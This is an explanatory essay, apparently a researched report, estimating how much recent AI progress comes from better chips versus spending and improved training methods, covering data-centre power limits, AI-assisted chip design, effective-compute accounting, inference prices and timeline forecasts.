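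Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and the IEA says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that new transmission lines can take several times as long to build as a data centre. The IEA expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to last several years, and its electricity forecast is lower because of them.

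*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the IEA in April 2026, projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. If speed per watt keeps rising by 40% per year, their computing power would grow roughly 16-fold in those five years, or about 74% per year. That would be much slower than in 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, according to Epoch AI.

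That calculation may be too pessimistic. AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity in 2025, and that increase combined with a 40% gain in efficiency doesn't fully explain how fast the stock of computing power grew. Part of the gap is probably chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. Still, computing power can't keep tripling every year on this electricity forecast unless efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

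Higher power use also makes data centres harder to build. The IEA says the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

### Running out of bits

Shorter number formats have been a quick way to raise peak speed, but they can't keep getting shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Training already loses some quality at 4 bits, and the shorter the numbers are, the larger the share of memory their scale factors take up.

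AI processors would be improving more slowly without shorter number formats. At equal precision, TPU 8t's peak speed is only 37% above Ironwood's. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second rose by about 20% per year, and that tensor cores and shorter formats added further gains. Tensor cores were also partly a one-time improvement, since a chip can switch from general-purpose arithmetic to dedicated matrix units only once.

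Users will see the benefits of 4-bit arithmetic more gradually than peak speeds suggest. Earlier number formats took three to four years to become widespread, so training could keep getting faster for some time after chipmakers stop adding shorter formats.

### Can AI speed up chip design?

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a chip. It places them one at a time, then uses a score for the finished layout to adjust its neural network. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

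Other researchers disputed Google's claims about AlphaChip. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested an open version in 2023 and found that older methods and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the group had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first and had given it much less computing power. Both objections are reasonable, since the system is supposed to improve with experience, but a method that needs far more computation should have to show a clear advantage.

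Google used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs, according to *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, a Swedish report in Elektroniktidningen on the start-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded. The layouts were therefore good enough to manufacture, though they may not have been better than those from other tools. The report also repeats a claim that development time fell from years to hours. This can apply to the layout step at most, because Jouppi and colleagues still estimate that it takes two to three years to design, make and deploy an accelerator.

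AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works on circuits and software instead of layouts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one of its circuit changes had gone into an upcoming TPU after engineers verified that the circuit still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve also found a way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones that made the operation 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about 5% of the total.

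By May 2026, Google DeepMind described its AlphaEvolve agent as a regular tool for optimising the next TPUs (*AlphaEvolve*, 2026). One of the agent's circuit designs, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, went into the silicon. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or energy the design saved.

OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, it estimates that changes proposed by the models cut the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by 13% and that of its matrix unit by 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The models also improved parts of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as a year of progress in less than five months.

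These percentages don't apply to whole chips, as Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out. Arithmetic units took up 30% of the first TPU. If they take up a similar share of Jalapeño, the savings would free only 3 to 4% of the chip. That is a useful gain for a few months of work, but small compared with the gain from a new generation of chips.

AI may do more to shorten the schedule. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* reports that Jalapeño took nine months to go from the first circuit code to a design ready for manufacture. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says this usually takes 18 months to two years, and gives much of the credit to the engineers who guided the models. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to AI, since Google designed, built and deployed the first TPU, a much simpler chip, in 15 months without such tools.

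In August 2026, Architect Labs said AI had developed almost all of one of its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, human engineers still generally choose the architecture and make the main design decisions.

Designing chips faster doesn't shorten manufacturing. The logic for an AI chip goes into production about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A better design doesn't create more memory or packaging capacity, but it can get more computation out of the available parts and electricity. Jalapeño's second version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than its first.

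## How much of AI progress comes from hardware

Better chips account directly for about an eighth of recent AI progress. They give developers more computation per dollar each year, which goes at least partly into larger training runs, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Spending has grown faster than chips have improved, and better methods have contributed slightly more than chips and spending together. Chips also contribute indirectly, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

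### Does a dollar buy more computation?

The 49% yearly rise in price-performance is the main evidence for the first step, but it is based on purchase prices, and renting chips has recently become more expensive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, from July 2026, reports that short-notice rental prices had risen by over 40% since February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the short-notice price.

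A chip's rent depends on what it can earn as well as on its speed. If a single H100 could run an AI model that did a software engineer's job, the chip should, by the post's calculation, rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the price at the time. In a shortage, chipmakers and chip owners can therefore keep most of the gain from faster chips. This is a good objection to the claim about dollars but a weaker one to the claim about computation, because faster chips still get more computation out of scarce parts and electricity.

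### Do developers use it for larger training runs?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computation used to pretrain leading models was growing four- to fivefold per year. Hardware price-performance was improving much more slowly, so most of the growth came from spending more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold per year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

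Only a small part of this money pays for final training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.)

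Doing 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly 3% of what Anthropic spent in one quarter. A GB300 GPU has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the work would take 28 million GPU-hours, or about $310 million at $11 per hour. At the 18% utilisation of Reflection's Beam run, the cost would be 7% of that quarter's spending.

Only part of any extra computation goes into larger training runs. The rest is used for experiments, serving customers and other work. The Dwarkesh Podcast post says that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went on inference in 2024 and gives half or more as a guess for the current share.

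Anthropic may be unusual, though. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

### Do larger runs produce more capable models?

Models become more capable when developers train them with more compute and change little else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

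Pretraining is a less reliable guide when models also differ in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the pretraining losses that OpenAI has published with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
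| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The reinforcement learning used for this also takes computation, so the table doesn't show that hardware was unimportant. But Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining, so the 15.5-point gain came mostly from using computation in a new way. Developers then scaled up reasoning training, and in 2025 the computation used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months.

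Progress in pretraining has recently sped up too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 per year since. Larger runs and better methods both reduce loss, so the curve alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from hardware. Part of the acceleration could also be a measurement problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

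### Dividing up the growth in effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in a training run multiplied by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since a reference year. If this year's methods need a sixth as much computation as last year's for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP this year is equivalent to one of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency does improve about sixfold per year:

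1. They measured how capability grows with training compute in the three Llama families. On average, it rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.
2. They subtracted this effect from the scores of the leading models. The remainder, which they attributed to better methods, grew by 0.297 units per year.
3. They converted that growth into an equivalent amount of compute: *e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

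The same data provide a check on how fast training runs have grown. The leading models gained about 0.55 units per year in total, which leaves 0.253 for larger runs. That corresponds to training compute growing by a factor of *e*^(0.253 / 0.168), or 4.5, per year, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

Price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.49 of that 4.5. The remaining factor of about 3 comes mainly from higher spending, but also from anything else that makes runs larger, such as training for longer. Effective compute therefore grows by

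1.49 (better chips) × 3.02 (spending) × 6 (methods) ≈ 27 times per year

Since the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The share of better chips is log 1.49 / log 27, or 12%. The table shows how the shares change when one input changes:

| Yearly growth | Better chips | Spending | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| Methods don't improve | 27% | 73% | 0% |
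| Methods improve 50-fold | 7% | 20% | 72% |
| Price-performance rises 36% | 9% | 36% | 54% |
| Price-performance rises 66% | 15% | 30% | 54% |
| Training compute only doubles | 16% | 12% | 72% |

Ho and colleagues' range, from no improvement to 50-fold, reflects their uncertainty about methods. It is so wide mainly because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ between the Llama families, from fourfold for Llama 2 to twentyfold for Llama 3.1.

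Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Under the central estimates, better methods account for only slightly more than half of progress. His statement would fit the last row if Anthropic's training runs grew more slowly than the industry's, as their modest size may suggest.

The timing of progress also suggests that better chips had a limited direct effect. Epoch AI found that the best capability score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Chip price-performance was nearly flat at the time, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

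Measures of efficiency may understate how much better methods contribute to progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold reduction in the computation needed for one image-classification result, but noted that such comparisons work only for results that older methods could also reach. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to achieve a new capability.

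They may also give methods too much credit, because some improvements in method use computation that nobody counts. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But producing good data can take a lot of computation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes reinforcement learning as a way of turning computation into data.

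Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that no one has a scale on which each point is the same amount of capability, as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heat. This problem affects shares of effective compute less because they are measured in units of computation, but they still assume that a single number can describe a model's quality.

### Gains that appear only at scale

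The accounting also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether this proportion changes with scale and judged any change negligible. Its data implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of this gain doesn't appear in small training runs. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total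 stayed below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, a transformer needed about an eighth of the computation an LSTM did. To reach a lower loss, it needed only 1/29. Extended to the larger runs of 2023, the trend gives a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7× |
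| Everything else they included | 2.6× |

These experiments also bear on the hardware lottery. They compare transformers and LSTMs at equal computation, so the transformer's advantage can't come only from keeping parallel chips busier. But the largest model had 29 million parameters, so extrapolating to much larger ones is uncertain, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers.

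The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In the same analysis, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that measure there is no yearly progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can mislead the accounting. The usual model is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* training compute. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

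*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling *A* changes nothing, because the run is too small to benefit from the better algorithms. Doubling *T* quadruples capability. Someone using the usual model would attribute half of that gain to better algorithms, although only compute had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain in methods, on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes that depend on scale. If the same proportion of today's progress in methods were credited to growth in training compute, the share credited to better chips would rise from 12% to about 25%. That probably overstates hardware's contribution, because researchers still had to invent the transformer. The paper on recursive self-improvement adds that researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow.

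Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect on current estimates is small if companies measure progress every few months. In his invented example, a method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows steadily between those points, three months of growth in training compute would raise it by only about 4%. The objection therefore applies more to estimates that cover a decade than to comparisons between successive models.

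### Compute as an input to research

Kaplan gives methods most of the credit for AI progress, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and an idea may look useless until they test it on a large model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. AlphaZero's development depended on compute in the same way.

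Gains from hardware also depend on better model designs. Patel and Han think these designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, rather than by saving computation at a given size.

Recent evidence from Anthropic shows why it matters which kind of compute one counts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

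Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic's Mythos model might owe its jump in capability to an unusually large increase in training compute, because it cost about five times as much to use. But Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. METR thinks most of the acceleration came from AI helping with research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

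Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. The speed of progress doubles only if research compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He says METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that this share falls to under half when the extra compute is taken into account. With the exponents above, labour would account for 55% of the 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.

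The exponents are uncertain, but better chips can speed up research even if the final training runs don't grow. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so some of the model's labour input depends on hardware too.

### If chips stopped improving tomorrow

In the central estimates, AI capability grows by 0.55 units a year, of which better chips contribute 0.067, spending 0.186 and methods 0.297. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing as before, progress would immediately slow by 12%, and a year's worth of progress would take almost 14 months.

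The indirect effect would build up over time. After a year, researchers would have a third less compute than with better chips and, by Tadepalli's model, would find improvements 16% more slowly. The table shows the pace of progress relative to today's, assuming research compute normally grows as fast as training compute. It also shows the reverse case, in which chips keep improving but spending stays constant.

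| | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps growing | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| Chips keep improving, spending stops growing | 66% | 45% | 24% |

Spending matters more than better chips in both the short and long run. The figures for later years are probably too low, because slower research would leave more of the easier discoveries still to be made, and developers could move compute from other uses to research. They still show why the 12% share understates how much hardware matters over several years.

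The first row also assumes that money can always buy more chips and the electricity to run them. If chips stopped improving, tripling computing power each year would mean tripling electricity use each year. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to take five years to triple their electricity use. If that forecast is right and speed per watt keeps rising at its recent rate, better chips would provide about 60% of the growth in these data centres' computing power. Methods would still account for most of the growth in effective compute.

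### The falling price of a given result

Hardware also affects how much it costs to use a model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold per year. This differs from progress in top scores, because a company could make last year's results much cheaper without producing a more capable model.

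Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate hardware from the other causes of falling prices. They used prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and counted only models that improved on the best available combination of price and score. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The team therefore treated the price trend for these models as a measure of technical progress. Rahman had found that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance fell by 30% per year, and they divided that out:

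| Test | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware explains about 23% of the fall in open-weight prices, but it would explain only 14% of a 13-fold fall. The share also depends on how capable the model is. Prices of models with the lowest GPQA scores fell by a factor of only 1.7 per year, and hardware could account for two thirds of that. Prices of models with the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, and hardware could account for about a tenth of that.

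The estimate for methods is rough, with a 90% interval for GPQA of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold per year. When the team included every open-weight model, the price for a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. The hardware adjustment is also a simplification, because generating text depends on memory bandwidth as well as computing speed.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Developers have used much of the saving to improve results rather than to cut costs.

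### Hardware in forecasts of AI

Some earlier forecasts started from how much computation developers could afford. CNAS, an American think tank, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest training runs could use about 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Better methods would contribute another factor of 1,000, raising effective compute to a million times GPT-4's, so computation and methods had equal shares of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

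Such forecasts depend only weakly on chip prices. If effective compute grows 27-fold per year, it grows a millionfold in 4.2 years. If chips stopped improving and nothing else changed, that would take 4.8 years. An error in the estimate of how fast methods improve could shift the date by much more.

Newer forecasts rely more on direct measurements of AI research. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's forecast, now unanimous, is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Forecasts of this kind treat hardware mainly as an input to research.

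AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling the pace of progress by limiting how much compute companies may use to develop frontier models. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. By Ho and colleagues' figures, halving the compute for a training run delays progress by only about two and a half months. Halving research compute as well would delay it further, since by Tadepalli's model this would slow the discovery of new methods by 27% for as long as the limit lasted.

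Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend mostly on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, better chips could bring more capable models sooner without speeding up most of the economic effects nearly as much.
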